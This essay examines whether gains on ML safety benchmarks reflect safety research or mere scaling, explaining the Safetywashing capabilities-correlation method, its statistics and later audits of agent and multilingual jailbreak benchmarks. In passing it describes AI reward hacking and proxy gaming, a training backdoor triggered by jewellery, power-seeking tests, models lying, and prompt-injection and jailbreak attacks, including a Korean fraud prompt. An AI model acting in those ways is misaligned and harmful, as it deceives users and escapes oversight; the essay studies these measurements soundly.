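# Safety research or scaling? Crediting progress on the 2021 list of unsolved ML safety problems

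## What did the 2021 list ask for, and who could claim credit for progress on it?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. ML safety is research that tries to keep such programs from doing harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. In September 2021, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published the paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They listed the problems in the field that they thought were ready for research, under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

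Scores on tests for many of these problems have risen in the five years since, but models have also grown enormously, and a larger model tends to do better at many things that nobody specifically tried to improve. A higher safety score may therefore be the result of safety research or only of building a bigger model.

Steinhardt and Schulman had helped write an earlier list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It described five research problems about accidents, including unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", where a system collects its reward without doing the job. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, these problems mostly fall under what the 2021 list calls robustness and alignment. The 2021 list added monitoring and systemic safety. Between the two lists, in 2020, OpenAI presented the large language model GPT-3, and much of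 the 2021 list consists of guesses about what very large models would do. In a comment on the list for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Hendrycks wrote that he had been gathering its content for five years, and that a version from the previous autumn would have been far more confused because he needed about a year after GPT-3 to reorient himself.

### The four pillars

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tie the four headings, or pillars, to a rough formula from safety engineering, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. A driver can cut the risk of injury by slowing down (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). Robustness work lowers a system's vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard in the model itself. Systemic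 safety addresses all three factors in the model's surroundings.

**Robustness** covers long-tail events and adversaries. A long-tail event is one so rare that the training data hardly contain it. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to market anomalies, triggered one another and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. A more everyday example is a stop sign that a self-driving car should ignore because a traffic officer is holding it upside down or because it is printed on a shirt. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that petabytes of driving data had not solved this problem. They also wanted systems to be more reliable than people, who handle such events badly too.

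Adversaries are people who alter an input on purpose to make the model err. Most research at the time let the attacker add only a small change δ to an image, with its size capped by ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called this too narrow. Someone who writes malware, for example, has no reason to keep the file looking like harmless software as long as it gets past the detector. The paper asked for defences against attacks that people can see and that the defender has not met before.

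**Monitoring** starts with anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs, or uses of a model, that are unlike anything it has handled. A detector has to catch nearly every anomaly while raising few false alarms, because operators start to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. To show how far the field had to go, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mentions that image detectors could not yet reliably flag pure random noise as unusual. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of those occasions. Honesty means that a model asserts only what it believes, even if that belief is wrong.

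Two more monitoring problems concern things hidden inside the model. A backdoor is a flaw that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later. The paper's example is a face-recognition lock that works perfectly, except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Emergent hazardous capabilities are dangerous skills that appear without being planned. GPT-3's harmless ability to do arithmetic had appeared this way as the model grew. The paper called for large research groups to scan their models for dangerous skills, and for methods that make a model forget them.

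**Alignment** is about what a system pursues. Human values are hard to specify. A website, for example, can count clicks but can't directly measure wellbeing. Values are also hard to optimise, since a system may know what is good and fail to act on it, as with sociopaths, who can have moral knowledge without moral inclinations. Another problem is proxy gaming, in which a system that pushes hard on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, tends to exploit the proxy's flaws. An agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also lists side effects, for which it proposes agents that prefer actions they can undo, and value clarification, which means building systems that reason about ethics well enough to correct the goals people give them.

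**Systemic safety** means using ML to make the world around a model safer. It covers cybersecurity and decision-making. For cybersecurity, the authors wanted programs that detect intruders and find and patch weak code, and they asked researchers to keep to clearly defensive work. For decision-making, tools that forecast events or raise overlooked considerations might help leaders handle powerful ML systems in a crisis. Nuclear weapons were reliable during the Cold War, but there were still several close calls because the institutions around them misread one another.

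In an appendix, the authors sorted all this into twelve problems and rated each for importance, neglect and tractability. Value clarification and side effects got the lowest mark for tractability, which the key defines as meaning that the field lacks the concepts for the problem, or that useful work on it probably has to wait for far more capable models. It would therefore be no surprise if general progress helped with those two.

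### The selection rule

Hendrycks and colleagues focused on "cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety" and on problems that seemed likely to get harder within the decade for other reasons, so their list was not exhaustive.

Under this rule, each listed problem is in effect a prediction that scaling alone will not solve it, though "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not spell this out. If models grow and a listed problem goes away without anyone working on it, the prediction was wrong. The paper had treated growth as a source of trouble, or at best as too little help against rising difficulty, but growth solved the problem. Working out what deserves credit for later progress therefore helps test these predictions.

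A higher benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a problem on the list has been solved. Several entries forecast that a problem will get worse, and such a forecast can hold even if a detector's score climbs from 60 to 80, as long as attacks outside the laboratory improve faster. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* predicted that long-tail events would get worse as ML systems worked in wider, more connected settings with more feedback loops, and that malicious users would use ML against the detectors. A 2021 benchmark cannot measure either change, and the decade is not over yet.

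The rule also fits some entries much better than others. For honesty, the paper claims that language models repeated more misconceptions as they got larger. For calibration, it notes only that models are often overconfident and doesn't argue that size makes this worse. For cybersecurity, the authors expected general progress to help defenders, since models that write better code can also patch it, but they worried that attackers would gain more.

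A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Hendrycks co-wrote, is more explicit. It covers most of the same problems, regrouping some, and estimates how far progress in general capabilities would help with each.

| Problem | Expected effect of general progress |
|---|---|
| Adversaries | Barely helps |
| Anomaly detection | Helps somewhat; some common training techniques do damage |
| Calibration | Often helps; some common training techniques do damage |
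| Honesty | Little evidence that it helps; lying may become a more workable strategy |
| Backdoors | No known effect |
| Moral decision-making | Can help |
| Value clarification | Helps |
| Avoiding needless power | Probably does harm |
| Cyber defence | Could help |
| Forecasting | Only loosely linked to intelligence; better retrieval of information could help |

Only one row contains a prediction of outright harm. So at least one of the list's authors never thought that scaling would be useless for every problem, and the predictions differ in strength. It would be mildly surprising at most if scaling made models better calibrated, but very surprising if scaling alone made them robust to adversaries.

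### Where a gain can come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two models' scores. A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets, and compute is the amount of calculation that training takes.

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and gains most of its general knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on much smaller sets of chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in general capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to work through an answer, though more compute in pretraining still helps.

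General scaling here means growth in parameters, data and compute, together with general-purpose training that does not aim at a safety property. A targeted safety method is a technique built to improve one safety property. Two examples are adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway, and unlearning, in which they try to remove particular dangerous knowledge from the model.

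Fine-tuning can improve both safety and general capabilities. A developer can use the same procedure, often in the same weeks, to make a chatbot better at following instructions and to make it refuse to help with a bomb. Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, counts instruction following and helpfulness as general capabilities, along with reasoning and data compression, but many people would classify both as alignment. Anyone dividing credit between safety research and scaling has to choose a classification, and that choice affects how much credit each gets.

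The car from the risk formula illustrates the problem of dividing credit. Suppose that a manufacturer's old car injures 100 drivers in every thousand crashes and its new car injures 50. Engineers gave the new car a stiffer body and better brakes to improve speed and handling, which corresponds to increasing a model's size and data. Mechanics adjusted the steering to suit ordinary customers, much as general fine-tuning suits a model to its users. The new car also has an airbag, which was added solely for safety. We can't tell from the fall in injuries alone which of these changes caused it.

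Two more crash tests would show how much each change contributed. Suppose the new car without its airbag injures 80 drivers, and the old car with an airbag added injures 85. General engineering alone then prevents 20 of the original 100 injuries, and the airbag alone prevents 15. Together they prevent 50, so 15 of those depend on the combination, perhaps because the airbag only fires at the right moment with the new car's sensors, and can't be credited to either change alone. The same would be true of some of the progress from a safety method that works only on a model capable enough to understand what the method teaches. Calling that shared part "mostly scaling" or "mostly safety research" would just be a choice of words.

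The two extra tests are the hard part with AI models. Few developers would pay to train a very large model twice to learn how it would have scored without the safety work. Outsiders usually see only a newer model with a higher score. Hendrycks made fun of this in his talk by describing a researcher who trains on ten times more data, sees the anomaly-detection score go up, and writes a paper claiming to have improved safety.

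Credit affects which problems researchers choose to work on. Hendrycks wants more than a third of all ML researchers to work on safety problems, and any year they spend on a problem that larger models would have fixed anyway is a year not spent on one that scaling leaves unsolved or makes worse. Crediting scaling for what a targeted method did is just as harmful, because people will stop working on such methods and wait for an improvement that never comes.

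Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, a study with Hendrycks as its last author. They concluded that general scaling alone can raise scores on many safety benchmarks, and that it is hard to tell in advance which ones.

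## How is a safety benchmark's link to general capability measured?

Ren and colleagues wanted to find out how far scaling alone can raise safety scores. They gave each model a capabilities score, a single number for its general capability, and then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark track this number. They called the result the capabilities correlation. The method requires only test results, so other researchers can repeat it on their own models.

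### One number for general capability

The starting point is a table B with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark, so that Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. One column might be MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and another GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words. Raw scores in different columns aren't comparable, because five points may be a big gain on one test and a trivial one on another. Ren and colleagues therefore standardise each column:

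Zᵢⱼ = (Bᵢⱼ − mean of column j) / (standard deviation of column j)

The standard deviation is the typical distance of the scores from their mean. An entry of +1 in table Z means the model scored one standard deviation above the mean on that benchmark.

Ren and colleagues then combine the columns into one number per model using principal component analysis, which takes the benchmarks' weights from the data instead of weighting them all equally, as a plain average would. With only two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its score on one test along the bottom and its score on the other up the side. If models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud running from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which this cloud is longest, and a model's position along it captures most of the information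 in its two scores. With twelve benchmarks, the cloud has twelve dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

In symbols, let C be the table of correlations between every pair of benchmarks. The analysis looks for a list of weights v, whose squares add up to 1, such that

C v = λ v

with λ as large as possible. The capabilities score is then the weighted sum of a model's standardised results:

Capabilities Scoreᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ Zᵢⱼ

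Dividing λ by the number of benchmarks gives the share of all the variation between models that this one number captures. If twelve benchmarks had nothing to do with one another, the share would be about a twelfth. Ren and colleagues got 70.8% for chat models and 78.3% for base models. (A base model has had only pretraining, while a chat or "instruct" model has also had fine-tuning.)

The score has no natural unit and can only be used to compare models within the same analysis. Among the chat models, it ranges from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat. With equal weights on the twelve tests, a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5, so the Qwen model's score corresponds to being roughly two standard deviations below average on every test.

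The choice of weights probably doesn't matter much, because benchmarks that all correlate strongly with one another end up with similar weights anyway. A reader raised the question under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a LessWrong forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues about the study. Co-author Adam Khoja (adamk) replied that he finds it more principled to give more weight to the benchmarks that separate models best, but suspects that plain averages would lead to very similar conclusions.

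### Comparing two rankings

Every safety benchmark must first be scored so that higher means safer. For attacks on a model, Ren and colleagues used the share that fail instead of the share that succeed. For a test of weapons-related knowledge, they inverted the accuracy, so that a model scores higher when it answers fewer questions correctly.

This step can reverse a conclusion. MACHIAVELLI is a set of text adventure games that tracks how often a model seeks power or harms others. One version of the paper by Ren and colleagues gives it capabilities correlations between −0.46 and −0.53, whereas the version in the NeurIPS proceedings gives 0.46 to 0.55. The sizes nearly match and the signs are opposite, which suggests that the two versions orient the scale differently. The sign determines whether power-seeking appears to get worse or better as models become more capable.

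The comparison itself uses Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. Rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by safety score, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. Ren and colleagues write ρ as a percentage, so 0.9 becomes 90%, but this doesn't mean that capability accounts for 90% of a gain.

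As an example, the table lists five invented models, A to E, from least to most capable, with their results on three invented safety tests.

| Model | Capabilities score | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 20 | 60 | 50.0 |
| B | −2 | 30 | 40 | 50.4 |
| C | 0 | 28 | 55 | 50.2 |
| D | 2 | 55 | 50 | 50.7 |
| E | 4 | 70 | 45 | 51.0 |
| **Rank correlation ρ** | | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
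| **Points gained per unit of capabilities score** | | 6.25 | −1.0 | 0.115 |

On Test 1, only B and C have swapped places. Their rank differences are 1 and −1 and the others are 0, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A developer can expect a more capable model to do better on this test, with or without any safety work.

On Test 2, the weakest model does best and the second weakest does worst. Here Σd² = 28 and ρ = 1 − 168/120 = −0.4. Five models are far too few to tell whether this negative correlation reflects a safety property that declines with capability. Shuffling the five scores at random would give a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time.

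### Correlation and slope

Test 3 ranks the models in the same order as Test 1, so its correlation is also 0.9, but the strongest model beats the weakest by only one point. Suppose a new safety method adds five points. On Test 1, a developer could get the same gain from a model that is 0.8 units more capable, and you couldn't tell from the score alone which had happened. On Test 3, a five-point gain would be five times the gap between the weakest and strongest models, so it would stand out despite the high correlation.

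Ren and colleagues allowed for this in a diagram of their method, where a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing (presenting a general capability gain as a safety advance) if it has both a high correlation and a high slope. A commenter called nostalgebraist objected, under the LessWrong post by adamk and colleagues, that the methods section never explained "slope". The natural reading is the slope of the regression line, the straight line that best fits a plot of safety scores against capabilities scores. For that line,

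slope = r × (standard deviation of safety scores / standard deviation of capabilities scores)

where r is Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the dots come to a straight line. The capabilities scores of a given panel are the same whichever safety benchmark you compare them with. Once you know the correlation, then, the only new information in the slope is how widely the safety scores vary. nostalgebraist thought it would be clearer to report that variation directly, next to the correlation. Alternatively, the paper could have used only the slope, since what makes a metric useful for safetywashing is that it rises a lot when capability rises.

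Khoja largely agreed, saying the team hadn't thought closely about which measure was preferable and had mainly wanted a standard one for all benchmarks. He wrote that if scores barely differ among models of very different capability, a targeted safety method will usually produce a disproportionately large improvement, even where the correlation is high. He added that this isn't always true, and that scores can be bunched together for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. For example, the test may be too easy. Most models in the study scored around 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, so a safety method couldn't raise scores much either.

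nostalgebraist's main point holds, though the formula applies to Pearson's r, and Spearman's ρ ignores distances altogether, so the paper's correlation and slope overlap somewhat less than the comment implies. Using the slope alone would also have a drawback. It depends on the units of the test, and a slope in percentage points can't be set beside one in the rating points of a chess-style leaderboard. Correlation has no units, which makes it convenient for comparing dozens of benchmarks, but a reader also needs to know how far apart the best and worst models are.

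### The panel and the yardsticks

The study covers 26 chat models and 27 base models from eight developers, all released in 2023 or 2024 with openly available parameters. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models because they couldn't easily obtain the models' probabilities for possible answers. They scored GPT-4o separately on ten of the benchmarks, and it clearly outscored every open model. The twelve capability benchmarks range from logic puzzles and common-sense questions to medical exams and competition mathematics. For image models, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, replaced the capabilities score.

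As a check that doesn't rely on capability benchmarks, the team also calculated a compute correlation, which is Spearman's ρ between a safety benchmark and training compute. Where nobody had published a figure for compute, they estimated it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. This formula gives about 8.4 × 10²³ training operations for a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, and nearly as many, 7.2 × 10²³, for one with only 8 billion parameters but 15 trillion tokens. It can therefore be misleading to judge a model's capability by size alone. Llama-3 8B Instruct has a capabilities score of 1.10, almost level with the 1.21 of the much larger but older Llama-2 70B Chat.

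Compute figures or estimates were available for 21 of the 26 chat models. In base models, the rank correlation between compute and the capabilities score is 96.5%, so for these models the two are almost interchangeable as measures of scale. This may be less true of newer models, whose capabilities depend more on work done after pretraining.

Ren and colleagues offer two comparisons for judging whether a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability is high. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in the study correlate with one another at 67.5% on average for chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. Ren and colleagues argue that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation isn't very distinct from general capability, and they count anything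 below 40% as low.

The 67.5% correlation and the 70.8% of captured variation give nearly the same information. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks correlated at exactly 67.5%, λ would be 1 + 11 × 0.675 ≈ 8.4, which is 70% of 12. More recent benchmarks are about as strongly correlated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories.

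The 67.5% yardstick, however, describes how closely one benchmark follows another, while a capabilities correlation describes how closely one benchmark follows a combination of twelve. Correlations with a combination run higher because it evens out the quirks of individual benchmarks. In chat models, the twelve benchmarks correlate with the capabilities score at 83% on average, from 61.5% for competition mathematics to 89.7% for medical questions. This is partly because each benchmark is included in the score. Even so, a safety benchmark at 67.5% probably follows general capability less closely than an ordinary capability benchmark does.

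Using these measures, Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlate highly with general capability. They never set a cut-off for "high", but their results show the basis for the estimate. The main sections tabulate or plot 22 results for chat models. Nine are above 60%, one is at about 46%, and twelve are below 40%. Some of the 22 are closely related, such as three tests of weapons-related knowledge and three sets of attacks on the same harmful requests. Counting each of these groups as one result leaves nine of 18 above 60%.

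Nine of the twelve low results are below zero. A figure near zero means that safety scores neither rise nor fall consistently as models become more capable, while a strongly negative one means that they fall. Calling both "unrelated to capability" would hide the properties that get worse, which need safety work more urgently. Even for benchmarks in the high group, the figure measures how scores correlate across models and doesn't show whether scaling produced the gain.

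### How much depends on the choices

A capabilities correlation depends on which models and which capability benchmarks are used to calculate it. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark choice by removing one benchmark at a time and recalculating the scores. No removal had more than a small effect on the scores of base models. The scores of chat models were more sensitive, and removing BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium-sized effect.

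Larger differences appeared when they built separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. AdvGLUE, a language test with deliberately altered sentences, correlates at 37% with the mathematics score and at 71% with the knowledge score, so whether its correlation with capability counts as low or high depends on the score used. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found that a single capability score leaves out some of the differences between models. Its principal component analysis found one large component and a second that barely stands out from noise. Models that score high on the second tend to do well at tasks that require acting over many steps, but badly at vision and mathematics.

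The classification of benchmarks also differs between versions of the study. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is one of the fourteen capability benchmarks in the NeurIPS version. In the other version, Ren and colleagues examine it as a safety benchmark because researchers had used it for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check.

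*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's general capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. Unlike basic principal component analysis, this method does not need a result for every model on every benchmark, which helps because older models have often never been tested on newer benchmarks. Epoch AI uses it to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model ranks higher on this index if it does well on harder benchmarks, and the index can compare models from periods so far apart that no single benchmark is informative for both.

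Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new safety benchmarks to report capabilities correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10. This isn't directly comparable with Ren and colleagues' figures because it is a Pearson correlation and uses LMArena ratings to measure capability. LMArena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Ren and colleagues treated its leaderboard as an alignment benchmark.

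The choice of models can matter even more. In the invented example, removing the weakest and strongest models lowers the correlation for Test 1 from 0.9 to 0.5. A panel of models ranging from half a billion to 180 billion parameters will tend to show higher correlations than a panel of closely matched models. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that sparse results covering many years also raise correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

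Small panels of models can also produce correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless agent behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

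A sample of 26 models is better than one of seven, but still small. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 65% across 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about 35% to 83%. The models also aren't fully independent, since eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen-1.5 family. The difference between correlations of 80% and 10% is therefore large enough to rely on, but a difference between 60% and 45% could easily be due to the choice of models.

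A single safety test can have several capabilities correlations, depending on how it is scored. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was unsafe. The score's correlation with MMLU is 0.71 if it averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 if it is only the share of safe records that the model recognises as safe. The 0.16 figure had been 0.85 on the first nine models.

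Each safety benchmark needs its own correlation with the capabilities score, because safety benchmarks aren't correlated strongly enough with one another to be combined into a single score the way capability benchmarks are. A general safety score would mix properties that don't rise and fall together. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the model rankings that 56 benchmarks produce. Tests of the same capability tend to rank models similarly, but tests of the same safety property often don't, and for refusal, safety detection and bias the correlations are frequently near or below zero. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and finds that a single underlying factor explains 47% of the variation, and that three factors are needed to describe the results adequately.

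## Does a high correlation show that scaling produced the gain?

No, a high capabilities correlation only supports a forecast that the next model will probably score higher on that safety test if it is more capable and its developer builds it in the usual way. The usual way includes whatever safety work developers normally do, so that work may have contributed to the gain. Similarly, if manufacturers fit airbags mainly to their faster cars, engine power will correlate with surviving a crash, even though the airbags protect the drivers and the engine power does not.

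Adam Khoja, who worked on the 2024 study, agreed in the comments on the LessWrong post by adamk and colleagues that the correlations don't show a causal link and might not hold for more capable models or for models with new safety techniques. He called them a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist with scale. How much more they can show depends on whether researchers can rule out other explanations.

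### Release date

A commenter called shash42 noted under the post by adamk and colleagues that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety research to draw on. Capability and safety scores could therefore rise together even if neither affects the other. shash42 added that if developers start removing weapons-related knowledge from new models, tests of that knowledge will begin to correlate positively with capability. Anyone who wants a low correlation could also get one by including more safety-trained models in the panel.

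The standard way to allow for a third factor is a partial correlation. Write c for capability, s for the safety score and t for release date. Then

r(c,s given t) = (r_cs − r_ct × r_st) / √((1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_st²))

The product r_ct × r_st is the correlation that capability and safety would have if date were their only connection. The formula subtracts this product from the observed correlation and rescales the result. If capability and safety correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with release date at 0.9, the numerator is 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01 and the denominator is 0.19. Controlling for date therefore takes the correlation from 0.8 to a partial correlation of about −0.05.

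This result doesn't show that scaling did nothing. If the correlation between capability and safety had been 0.85 instead of 0.8, the correlation after controlling for date would have been 0.21, and at 0.9 it would have been 0.47. A measured correlation of 0.8 across 26 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, so the sample is too small to distinguish these cases. Date accounts for 81% of the variation in capability (0.9²), which leaves only 19% to compare with safety.

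Release date is also a poor stand-in for safety work. Developers have improved their safety training over time, but they have also used more compute, better data and better general-purpose training, so subtracting the effect of date removes part of the effect of scaling along with that of safety research.

Khoja's answer was to compare models that developers built with the same mix of techniques. An early draft of the 2024 study put more emphasis on these groups, or "model classes", and he thinks the method makes most sense within one class or even one model family. Base models are one such class. They have had no safety fine-tuning, so it can't explain a correlation between their capabilities and their scores on a safety benchmark. Khoja reported that the correlations for base and chat models differed on tests of alignment, truthfulness and toxicity, but less, and less consistently, than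 the team had expected.

I think this is the 2024 study's best evidence against shash42's explanation, at least for those tests. It isn't conclusive, because newer base models may have learned from web text that includes answers from safety-trained chatbots.

### Size ladders

A cleaner comparison uses a size ladder, meaning several sizes of one model built in much the same way. These models share a release date and should have similar safety techniques.

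Wang and colleagues' results include two short series of models of increasing size, although they didn't set out to study size. The table shows scores on three of their safety tests next to scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm tests how a model with tools responds to requests to carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent tests how a model responds to an attacker's instructions hidden in material it reads while working. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether records of other agents' behaviour are unsafe. Higher is better in every column.

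| Model | GPQA (%) | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

On AgentHarm, the larger Llama model does worse than the smaller one, while the GPT-4.1 models improve with size. A panel that mixed the two families would average two opposite trends. Part of the Llama result may come from the scoring. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a weak model that attempts the task and fails gets the same score as one that refuses.

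These ladders are weak evidence because they have only two and three rungs, and each model took each test once. Any ladder can also hide the effect of size, because developers sometimes train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on some of the larger model's behaviour. And a ladder varies mainly size, whereas general scaling also includes better data and better general-purpose training.

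The same results show that a newer model isn't always safer. Llama-3.3-70B is the same size as the earlier Llama-3.1-70B and scores slightly higher on GPQA, at 50.0%, but its AgentHarm score is 0.39, half the older model's 0.78.

### Small panels

The comparison between these benchmarks comes from a July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They ran four benchmarks with the official code on up to 22 models from nine developers. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

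The trade-off described earlier, between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks in AgentHarm, appeared in the audit's first seven models but vanished among 18, where the correlation was +0.02. Eighteen models is still a small sample. When the researchers removed one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They estimate that a panel of 18 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least 0.62. The larger panel therefore refutes the strong trade-off seen in the first seven models, but a moderate relation in either direction could still exist.

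Anyone reporting a capabilities correlation could easily check it by removing each developer in turn. A stricter check is to resample the panel at random many times, drawing whole developers instead of single models, because models from one company resemble one another. Wang and colleagues did this for their strongest result, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests after controlling for general knowledge, and got a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Even though the two tests measure much the same thing, the data show little more than that the correlation is positive.

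### The choice of score

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines recall R, the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and precision P, the share of flagged records that are unsafe.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the current version of R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571 = 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

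Two other models have almost the same F1 score but very different accuracy on harmless records. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passes 97% of these records and gets an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B passes only 4% of them because it calls almost everything unsafe, yet its published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, does distinguish them. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for the Llama model, close to the 0.5 that a model would get by always answering "unsafe".

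As noted earlier, R-Judge's correlation with capability also depends on the choice of score. F1 gives the highest figure of all.

| Way of scoring R-Judge | Rank correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| Share of harmless records recognised | 0.16 |
| Share of unsafe records recognised | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.76 |

Balanced accuracy is the most sensible of the four measures, because a model can't do well on it by favoring one answer. By that measure, R-Judge scores correlate strongly with general knowledge, which is plausible for a test of reading a record and spotting what went wrong. The 0.16 figure doesn't show that R-Judge is independent of capability, because it leaves out every unsafe record in the test. To avoid this problem, evaluators can publish success rates on both kinds of record and check what a program that always gives the same answer would score.

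### A hundred data points from ten models

Panels can also look larger than they are. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The prompts were built around local circumstances. One Korean prompt asks for help with fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that Korean tenants pay instead of monthly rent. The paper also measured each model's general ability in each language with 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU.

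This gave 100 combinations of model and language. Across them, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. The team then removed the model and language averages. For a score y of model m in language l, this means calculating

y(m,l) − average for model m − average for language l + overall average

The correlation between what remained of the two scores was −0.03.

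Differences between developers' averages can create a correlation, as an invented example shows. Suppose one developer has three models with capabilities scores of 1, 2 and 3, and all three score 20 on a safety test. Another developer's models have capabilities scores of 6, 7 and 8, and all score 80 on the test. The pooled correlation is 0.95, but neither developer's models get safer as they become more capable. The second developer may simply have done more safety work.

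The −0.03 doesn't refute the claim that more capable models resist attacks better, however. A capabilities correlation is about differences between models, and the subtraction removes all of those. After the subtraction, a model that is unusually weak in Turkish, compared with both its own results in other languages and other models' results in Turkish, is apparently not also unusually easy to attack in Turkish.

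It does show that the −0.47 comes from differences between ten models and between ten languages, so the 100 combinations aren't 100 separate pieces of evidence. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in a million with 100 independent points, but about one time in six with ten.

Measurement error may also have pulled the −0.03 towards zero. Average MMLU accuracy by language ranges only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, while the margin of error for one model in one language is about three points. The remainder after subtracting the averages is therefore partly noise. It can't be all noise, because Choi and colleagues ran the same calculation for a test of cultural awareness and the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.23, not to zero.

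Comparing individual models avoids some of these difficulties. On Korean MMLU, the Korean model A.X-K1 scores 82.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 84.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Attacks in Korean succeed 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1 and 45.3% against GPT-5.4. General knowledge, at least as MMLU measures it, can't explain such a large gap in attack success. The comparison may even be unfair to GPT-5.4, since the test includes only attacks that had worked on one of three other models, two of them made by OpenAI.

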